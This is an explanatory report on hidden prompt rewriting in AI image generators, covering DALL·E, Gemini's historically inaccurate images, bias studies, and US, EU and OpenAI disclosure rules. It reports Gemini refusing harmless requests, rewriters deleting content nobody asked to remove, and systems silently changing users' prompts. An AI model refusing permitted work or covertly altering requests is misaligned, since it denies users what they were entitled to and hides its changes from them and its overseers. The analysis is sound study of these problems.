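The experiment's rewriter had to return a reason for its changes with each new prompt. The reasons went to the researchers, but a service could return them to developers.

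### DALL·E 3 with rewriting discouraged

VALOR, SPOT and iterative refinement mainly target content such as sex, violence and hate. None of their tests measures the removal of public figures' names or artists' styles, which were the main targets of DALL·E 3's safety rewrites. OVERT has some indirect evidence about those targets.

When testing DALL·E 3's API, Cheng and colleagues put a sentence in front of every prompt asking GPT-4 not to add detail, the same workaround that OpenAI had suggested to developers. Their results therefore give some idea of how well the API's other safeguards worked with less rewriting:

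| Harmful prompts about | Refused | Refused or drawn safely |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 98.5% | 99.5% |
| Private individuals | 55.0% | 64.0% |
| Copyright | 34.5% | 40.0% |

Almost no sexual content was left for a rewriter to catch, but 60% of the harmful copyright prompts produced a picture that the judges considered harmful. A developer who turned rewriting off would therefore have given up very little protection for sexual content and possibly a good deal for copyright.

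Three vision-language models judged the results by majority vote. Given both the prompt and the picture, they classified 60% of the copyright results as harmful. Given only the picture, they classified 13% as harmful. The prompt can make an innocent-looking picture seem harmful, so the higher figure may overstate how many pictures would be harmful by themselves.

The experiment with 2,059 people showed that the workaround was also unreliable, so some safety rewrites may have continued in Cheng and colleagues' tests. To measure the rewriter's effect, they would have had to send the same harmful prompts again without the extra sentence. Outside researchers can no longer run that comparison because OpenAI has retired DALL·E 3.

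## Gemini's hidden additions and the disclosure rules made since

In February 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot drew Black and Asian soldiers when users asked for German troops of the Second World War. The system had probably added demographic terms to their prompts without showing them. Since then, the US government, the European Union and OpenAI have set rules on what AI companies or their models should disclose. Some of these rules could help a developer find out that a rewriter exists, but none gives the developer a right to switch it off.

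### The words on the sign

OpenAI faced a smaller version of the same dispute in 2022. On 18 July, it announced a technique to make DALL·E 2's pictures of people better reflect the diversity of the world's population. According to *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2*, the technique worked "at the system level" whenever a prompt described someone, such as a firefighter, without giving a race or gender. Users were 12 times more likely to say that the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds. OpenAI didn't explain what the technique did, and the figure doesn't show whether users got the pictures they wanted.

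Users discovered the additions with prompts that stopped mid-sentence. If a system adds a word to the end of "a person holding a sign that says", the image model may well paint that word on the sign. New Scientist's *AI art tool DALL-E 2 adds 'black' or 'female'* (2022) reports that Richard Zhang of Adobe Research tried this prompt and got a Black woman holding a sign that read "BLACK". Two similar prompts for pixel art produced the words "FEMALE" and "BLACK MALE". *A Sign That Spells* (Offert and Phan, 2022) credits the writer Andy Baio with a similar test on the day of the announcement.

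A Berkeley researcher told New Scientist that image models rarely produced readable text unless it was in the prompt. Such text was therefore stronger evidence of hidden additions than odd pictures alone, which image models often produce. An OpenAI spokesperson then confirmed that the company modified "underspecified" prompts, adding a race and gender "with weights based on the world's population".

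Offert and Phan object that OpenAI put words in the user's mouth: "It did not fix the model but the user." That is fair, and the model's skewed defaults remained. But for a developer, changing the prompt has one advantage over retraining the model. A provider can show the developer the added words or leave them out on request, which it can't do with a change to the model's weights. OpenAI offered developers neither option in 2022.

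### What Google admitted about Gemini

Google added pictures of people to the Gemini app in early February 2024, using its Imagen 2 model. Within three weeks, users were sharing results that made no historical sense. Ars Technica's *Google's hidden AI diversity prompts lead to outcry over historically inaccurate images* (2024) reproduces some of them, including Gemini's response to a request for a "historically accurate" medieval British king. Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini's people pictures* repeats an observation that Gemini also seemed to refuse every request for a picture of white men. On 22 February, Google suspended Gemini's ability to generate pictures of people.

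A Google senior vice president explained the next day what had gone wrong. Raghavan (2024), in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, described two separate faults:

- Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people, and the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range".
- Over time, the model had become much more cautious than Google intended, and it refused some harmless prompts.

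The first fault was that Gemini changed what users had asked for, and the second was that it refused requests it should have accepted. Raghavan's account gives no reason to think that prompt rewriting caused the refusals, although Platformer blames it for both faults.

Other Google leaders added little technical detail. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said that a "well-intended feature" had been applied "too bluntly" (Mobile Marketing Magazine, *Google DeepMind CEO pledges Gemini will be back 'in a few weeks'*, 2024). Google co-founder Sergey Brin mostly blamed a lack of thorough testing (Fortune, 2024).

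Raghavan's post doesn't mention prompt rewriting, so the evidence for it comes from other sources. Ars Technica wrote that Gemini "seems to" insert terms such as "South Asian" or "non-binary" into prompts, relying partly on an X user who had persuaded Gemini to describe how the system worked. A chatbot can invent an account of how it works, but Gemini's description matched what the reporters knew about such systems.

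A more detailed account comes from Solana, in *Google's Culture of Fear*, who interviewed Google employees without naming them. By this account, a request passed through these steps:

1. Gemini recognised that the user wanted a picture and sent the request to a smaller language model that existed only to rewrite prompts.
2. The smaller model turned it into several more specific prompts. "Show me an auto mechanic" might become an Asian mechanic laughing in overalls, a Black woman holding a wrench and a Native American mechanic in a hard hat.
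3. The image system checked these prompts against Google's safety policy, which covered things like self-harm and pictures of real people.
4. It drew the pictures, checked them again and returned them to the user.

Google had reportedly trained the smaller model on examples written by a third language model, which followed several pages of instructions about diversity. Solana's article is openly hostile to Google's diversity policies and doesn't reproduce those instructions. But its description is specific and technically ordinary, and it fits Google's explanation. If Google had trained a model to rewrite prompts, Raghavan could accurately call the result "tuning".

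It is therefore well established that Google adjusted Gemini to vary the people in its pictures, and that this caused the historical errors. The adjustment very likely worked by rewriting prompts, though Google has not confirmed this. Sending identical prompts to Imagen 2 outside the Gemini app would have helped to settle the question. If Imagen 2 had drawn white medieval kings, the errors would have come from something the app added.

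If the app had displayed the final prompt, a user who asked for a medieval king could have seen an added ethnicity and understood the picture at once. Without the prompt, people had to guess whether the cause was a deliberate policy, a bug or a badly trained image model, and some concluded that Google was purposely discriminating against white people.

### The case for adding descriptions, and the case against

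Gemini's failure doesn't settle whether demographic rewriting is a bad idea. If a prompt asks for a doctor without describing one, an image model still has to give the doctor some appearance, and without intervention it will usually produce whatever was most common in its training data. Platformer points out that a chatbot often doesn't know who its users are or whom they expect to see, so showing different people across a set of four pictures makes it more likely that one will suit the user. This argument is strongest for requests like Google's own example, someone walking a dog.

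A rule that looks only for missing ethnic descriptions fails when the request already determines what the people should look like. It will treat "a German soldier in 1943" like "a person walking a dog", because neither mentions race. Gemini's product lead, Jack Krawczyk, acknowledged at the time that historical contexts have "more nuance to them". Ars Technica relays a criticism from The Verge that some of the pictures hid the history of racial and sexual discrimination. For instance, a picture of a diverse eighteenth-century parliament would suggest that parliament had admitted everyone.

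The opposite error is common too. Brookings' *Rendering misrepresentation* (2024) observes that attempts to correct the bias had either failed to depict diverse people or put diversity where it didn't belong. Dave Willner, a former head of trust and safety at OpenAI, told Platformer that the problem could be solved with a lot of work, and that Google's staff probably hadn't had the resources to do it in the time available.

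#### A test with four language models

In *Using LLMs as prompt modifier to avoid biases in AI image generators*, Peinl (2025) measured both the benefit and the damage of rewriting prompts to reduce bias. Peinl collected 41 prompts, mostly from earlier research on bias, and had four language models identify likely biases in each prompt and rewrite it to counter them. Three open-weight image models each generated four pictures for every original and rewritten prompt, 2,460 in total. Three other AI models estimated the gender, age and ethnicity of the people shown, and Peinl checked the unusual values by hand.

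These are the results for 14 prompts about jobs, drawn by Stable Diffusion 3.5:

| Rewriter | Women | People who weren't white | Job prompts on which one gender was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.0% | 25.4% | 12 |
| ChatGPT | 46.6% | 56.9% | 1 |
| Claude | 44.1% | 54.4% | 0 |
| Llama | 45.9% | 47.5% | 7 |
| Mistral | 49.1% | 56.1% | 2 |

The last column shows the benefit of rewriting most clearly. Without it, 12 of the 14 jobs produced four pictures of only men or four of only women. This is hard to see in the overall share of women, because the all-male and all-female sets partly cancel out.

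Each row describes only about 60 people, so the percentages are less precise than they look. More variety also isn't always more accurate. Peinl notes that women make up 11% of volunteer firefighters in Germany and under 3% of professional ones, so even one woman in four pictures over-represents them. The study didn't survey users about which pictures they preferred.

Peinl also included five prompts modelled on the Gemini incident, such as "king of England" and "Viking". The language models mostly handled them correctly, which suggests that a rewriter can avoid Gemini's mistake. However, Mistral made three of its four English kings women and also specified a person of colour. ChatGPT specified a female pope, but Stable Diffusion drew a Black pope instead.

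Detailed prompts caused more trouble. Peinl took five from a website where people share AI pictures and their prompts, and the language models flagged content for removal that had little to do with diversity, including the gun in "soldier with a gun" and the copyrighted character Doctor Strange. A rewriter asked to reduce bias had started making safety rewrites. A developer who accepted demographic rewriting for its stated purpose could also lose a character's name, and would need to read the new prompt to find out.

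These results support applying demographic rewriting to short, open requests and leaving detailed ones alone. Peinl suggests instructing the rewriter to do this and letting users edit part of its instructions. Rewriting also slows image generation. On Peinl's university system, the language model took about 20 seconds to write the prompts, compared with 14 seconds to draw four pictures.

### Letting the user choose the target

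Providers that add demographic terms to prompts must also choose a target population, and they have chosen different ones. OpenAI weighted DALL·E 2's additions by the world's population, while Krawczyk said that Google designed its image generation to reflect its global user base. Someone illustrating a brochure for a clinic in Nairobi or Oslo might reasonably want a different target, such as the local population.

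Nizam and Davis (2026), in *Who Defines Fairness?*, describe a system that lets the user make this choice. The user can ask for equal shares of each group, shares that match US or worldwide statistics, or a distribution of their own. If the user asks for statistics, a language model looks up the figures for the job in question and returns them with its sources and a confidence score.

The system then divides the pictures among the groups:

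number of pictures for a group ≈ the group's target share × total number of pictures

In one of the paper's examples, the target for doctors is 55.2% white, 19.7% Asian, 5.8% Black and 19.3% other. For 50 pictures, the formula gives 27.6, 9.85, 2.9 and 9.65. After rounding to whole pictures that add up to 50, the system would draw 27, 10, 3 and 10, each from a prompt that states the group. When the language model finds no reliable statistics, as with "a smiling person", the system uses equal shares of six skin tones.

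It saves each original prompt, the rewritten versions, the target, the confidence score and the sources in a structured file. A developer could use this file to answer a complaint about a picture. DALL·E 3's `revised_prompt` would have shown the same developer that a doctor had become "a South Asian man", but not the overall balance OpenAI was aiming for.

#### How closely the pictures matched

To measure the result, Nizam and Davis sorted the faces into light, medium and dark skin tones and added up the squared gaps between the actual and target shares:

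error = Σ (actual share − target share)²

A set with 50% light, 30% medium and 20% dark skin would score about 0.047 against a target of one-third each, and a perfect match would score 0. They tested 30 jobs, with 50 pictures for each job before and after rewriting:

| Method, using the same image model | Average error against equal shares |
|---|---|
| Original prompt | 0.129 |
| EntiGen, which adds fixed phrases to the prompt | 0.378 |
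| Fair Diffusion, which steers the image model itself | 0.086 |
| Nizam and Davis's system | 0.030 |

EntiGen produced a worse balance of skin tones than the unaltered prompts did. For high-status jobs such as doctor and judge, the original prompts produced almost no dark-skinned people. With EntiGen, 77.9% were dark-skinned, against a target of 33.3%. Nizam and Davis think the image model responds more strongly to descriptions of dark skin because captions in the training data mention it more often than light skin. They didn't check the captions, but the overshoot shows why a provider has to measure the pictures as well as the words it adds.

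The comparison has some weaknesses. The designers of the winning system ran it, and they measured skin tone with software that lighting can make inaccurate. The rewritten prompts also name ethnic groups, which don't correspond neatly to skin tones. For DALL·E 2, the paper reports that the error for high-status jobs fell by 80.3%, but the two errors printed beside that figure, 0.0371 and 0.0168, give a fall of about 55%.

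The method suits a batch of pictures better than a single one. A target of 55.2% white can't be applied to one person, so if an end user of the greeting-card app asks for one doctor, the app would have to pick a group at random or ask. A target taken from today's workforce would also be wrong for a medieval king. Users can request "demographically neutral" pictures, but the system responds with equal shares by default, so that option doesn't turn the rewriting off. Nizam and Davis also recognise that people could set a target that excludes a group. When they tested a target of 80% Black people, the pictures followed it closely, so a target that excluded Black people might work just as well.

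### The US order on "woke AI"

President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), on 23 July 2025. It gives the Gemini incident as an example without naming Google, describing an AI model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's founders. The order attributes the changes to how the model was trained and doesn't mention prompts.

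According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Prevents Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), federal agencies may buy only large language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" covers historical accuracy and objectivity, among other things. "Ideological neutrality" means that a model must not manipulate its answers in favour of doctrines such as diversity, equity and inclusion.

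Under an exception to the second principle, a company may build an ideological judgement into a model's output if the judgement is "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user". If an agency's staff asked for a picture of a judge and the system quietly added "South Asian", that might break the principle, since the order treats diversity programmes as an ideology. If the app showed the added words beside the picture, the company could argue that the exception applied. The order therefore gives companies a reason to show demographic rewrites to end users as well as developers. It gives them much less reason to tell someone that Serena Williams's name was removed from their card, because removing a celebrity's name isn't obviously an ideological judgement.

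#### What vendors have to disclose

The Office of Management and Budget told agencies how to apply the order in Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, a memo of 11 December 2025. Agencies have to request some information in every purchase and may request more when the planned use calls for it. ExecutiveGov lists the main categories, and Fox Rothschild's *New OMB Memo Imposes Detailed New Disclosure Requirement on Government Contractors* (2025) breaks some of them down further:

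| Information | Does the agency have to request it? | What it could reveal about a rewriter |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable use policy | Yes | Which subjects the provider forbids |
| Model, system or data card | Yes | That rewriting exists, if the card mentions it |
| Resources for end users | Yes | How to word a request, perhaps |
| A way for end users to report bad outputs | Yes | Nothing directly |
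| System-level prompts | No | The rewriter's standing instructions |
| Types of output that filters restrict | No | Which requests the provider blocks |
| Changes made to comply with non-federal or foreign rules | No | Rewriting added to satisfy a state's deepfake law, for example |
| Enterprise-level controls | No | Whether the customer can change the settings |
| Modifications by third parties | No | A repair step added by a host, such as fal's `auto_fix` |

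The order does not automatically require vendors to disclose the information that would reveal most about a rewriter. A vendor has to hand over its system instructions only if the agency asks for them. According to PolicyRisk, vendors may also show compliance with the neutrality principle through a system prompt, a specification, evaluations or other documents, so a vendor could offer test results and keep its instructions private.

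#### Whether the rules reach a rewriter

The order defines a large language model as one that generates natural-language responses to users' prompts. A model that produces only pictures doesn't fit that definition. A rewriter arguably does, because it takes a user's prompt and writes a new one, even though the new prompt goes to the image model and not to the user. A chatbot that also makes pictures, such as Gemini or ChatGPT, fits more clearly, since the agency is buying a language model.

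The memo directs agencies to seek enough information to assess a vendor's risk management at the "model, system, and/or application level", in a passage quoted in the Washington Examiner's *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts*. A prompt rewriter operates at the system level, between the user and the image model, so an agency that bought an image service through a chatbot could reasonably ask for the rewriter's instructions. But neither the order nor the memo mentions prompt rewriting, so an agency that doesn't know to ask about it may never learn that it happens.

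The disclosure goes to the government as a customer, and other developers benefit only indirectly. If the National Park Service bought the greeting-card app, the app's developer would become a vendor and might need the image provider's help to answer the agency's questions. A company that documented its rewriter for one such sale could easily share the document with everyone else, but it wouldn't have to.

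Enforcement is also limited. Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban "Woke AI," White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* explains that the memo requires information from vendors but doesn't ban any particular model. The memo exempts national security systems. Hickok (2026) criticises it for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for scrutinising existing contracts too weakly. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their procedures, according to Government Executive (2025). In May, the Department of Energy (2026) issued a letter on the principles to guide its purchasing.

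An agency that learns about a rewriter can ask for a way to turn it off during negotiations, or buy from another vendor. A vendor might agree because the federal government is such a large customer. The memo only lets agencies ask about enterprise-level controls and doesn't require vendors to offer any.

### The EU AI Act's duty to inform developers

The European Union's AI Act comes closer to addressing the developer's situation. Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose AI models to give businesses that build on those models enough documentation to understand the models' capabilities and limitations and to meet their own duties under the Act. Providers may still protect trade secrets and confidential business information.

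Annex XII sets out the minimum contents. They include:

- the tasks the model is meant for and the acceptable use policy
- its architecture, number of parameters and licence
- how it interacts with hardware or software that isn't part of the model
- the type, format and maximum size of its inputs and outputs
- the technical means needed to integrate it, such as instructions for use
- the type and origin of the training data, and how the provider selected it

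An image model can count as general-purpose. As a rule of thumb, the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 treat a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations to train and can generate language or turn text into images or video. The rule is only indicative, since a model above the threshold may still be too narrow to qualify. Providers don't always publish their training figures, so a developer may not be able to tell whether a particular image model is covered.

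#### What applies in December 2026

These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. The Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. DALL·E 3 was one of these, and OpenAI retired it before the deadline. GPT-Image-2.6, released in November 2026, had to comply from release if it counts as a general-purpose model.

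Providers of free and open-source models don't have to supply this documentation unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk. That exemption matters less for prompt rewriting, because a developer who runs an open model can decide what text it receives.

#### Whether the documentation has to mention a rewriter

The list in Annex XII doesn't mention prompt rewriting, system instructions or content filters. It covers a model, and a rewriter is usually a second model placed in front of the image model. On a narrow reading, a provider could document the image model fully and leave the rewriter out.

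A broader reading seems better. The list includes how the model interacts with outside software, and a rewriter that supplies every prompt is a clear example. The main duty also goes further than the list, since developers must be able to understand the model's limitations. If developers can reach an image model only through a rewriter that deletes public figures' names, the developer of the card app can't understand what the service will do without knowing about the deletions. The Act doesn't expressly settle the point, and a provider could reply that the limitation belongs to its service and not to its model.

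Even the broader reading would require only general documentation. A page stating that a language model rewrites every prompt and removes public figures' names might be enough. The provider wouldn't have to publish the rewriter's full instructions, which it could try to protect as a trade secret. It also wouldn't have to return a field like `revised_prompt` or flag the request in which it replaced Serena Williams's name.

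Developers can also request information under the Commission's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, which OpenAI, Google and Microsoft have signed. Signatories promise to answer, normally within 14 days, requests for further information that a developer needs to understand a model's capabilities and limitations. A developer could ask whether GPT-Image-2.6 rewrites prompts sent through the Image API, which OpenAI's documentation doesn't make clear.

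Article 53 requires providers to disclose information, so a provider could comply fully and still make rewriting compulsory. Another part of the Act requires companies to mark AI-generated pictures as artificial, but end users can't learn from that mark whether their prompt was rewritten.

### OpenAI's Model Spec and partial compliance

OpenAI's own Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, applies more directly to silent rewrites. OpenAI reorganised it on 29 October 2026 around five values, one of which is honesty and transparency. Another is faithfulness to human intent, under which a model should ordinarily treat a person's instructions as the clearest signal of what they want.

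Under the honesty rules in the 2025 versions, a model that won't do everything it was asked should either help as well as it can or make clear where it is falling short. Passing off a deliberately weakened answer as its best work counts as deception. A model that declines part of a task should disclose that, although it may withhold the reason when giving one would be unwise.

For image generators, this distinguishes telling users that a request was changed from explaining why. A chatbot that won't draw Serena Williams could say "I've drawn a tennis player who isn't a real person" without revealing which rule applied or how to get round it. The end user would then know that the chatbot had deliberately drawn a stranger on the card. But the instructions that users extracted from ChatGPT in 2023 required it to replace names silently. This didn't violate the Model Spec, which OpenAI first published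 in 2024.

How well the Spec fits a rewriter depends on where the rewriting happens. In ChatGPT and the Responses API, a general-purpose language model writes the image prompt and can also write to the user. The Spec plainly covers that model, which could comply by disclosing the change in a sentence beside the picture. A rewriter inside an image API can't write to the user, because its output goes only to the image model. The honesty principle still makes sense there, but OpenAI would have to build it into the API, for example with a field that reports a removed name.

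The same problem arises when an image model tones down a request by itself, because a model that returns only a picture cannot also return an explanation of what it left out.

Developers can cite the Spec in a complaint, but it states OpenAI's intentions and is not a contract term or a law. It also covers how a model should treat a request but does not cover which settings an API should have. OpenAI could fully comply by announcing every change, without letting developers prevent them.
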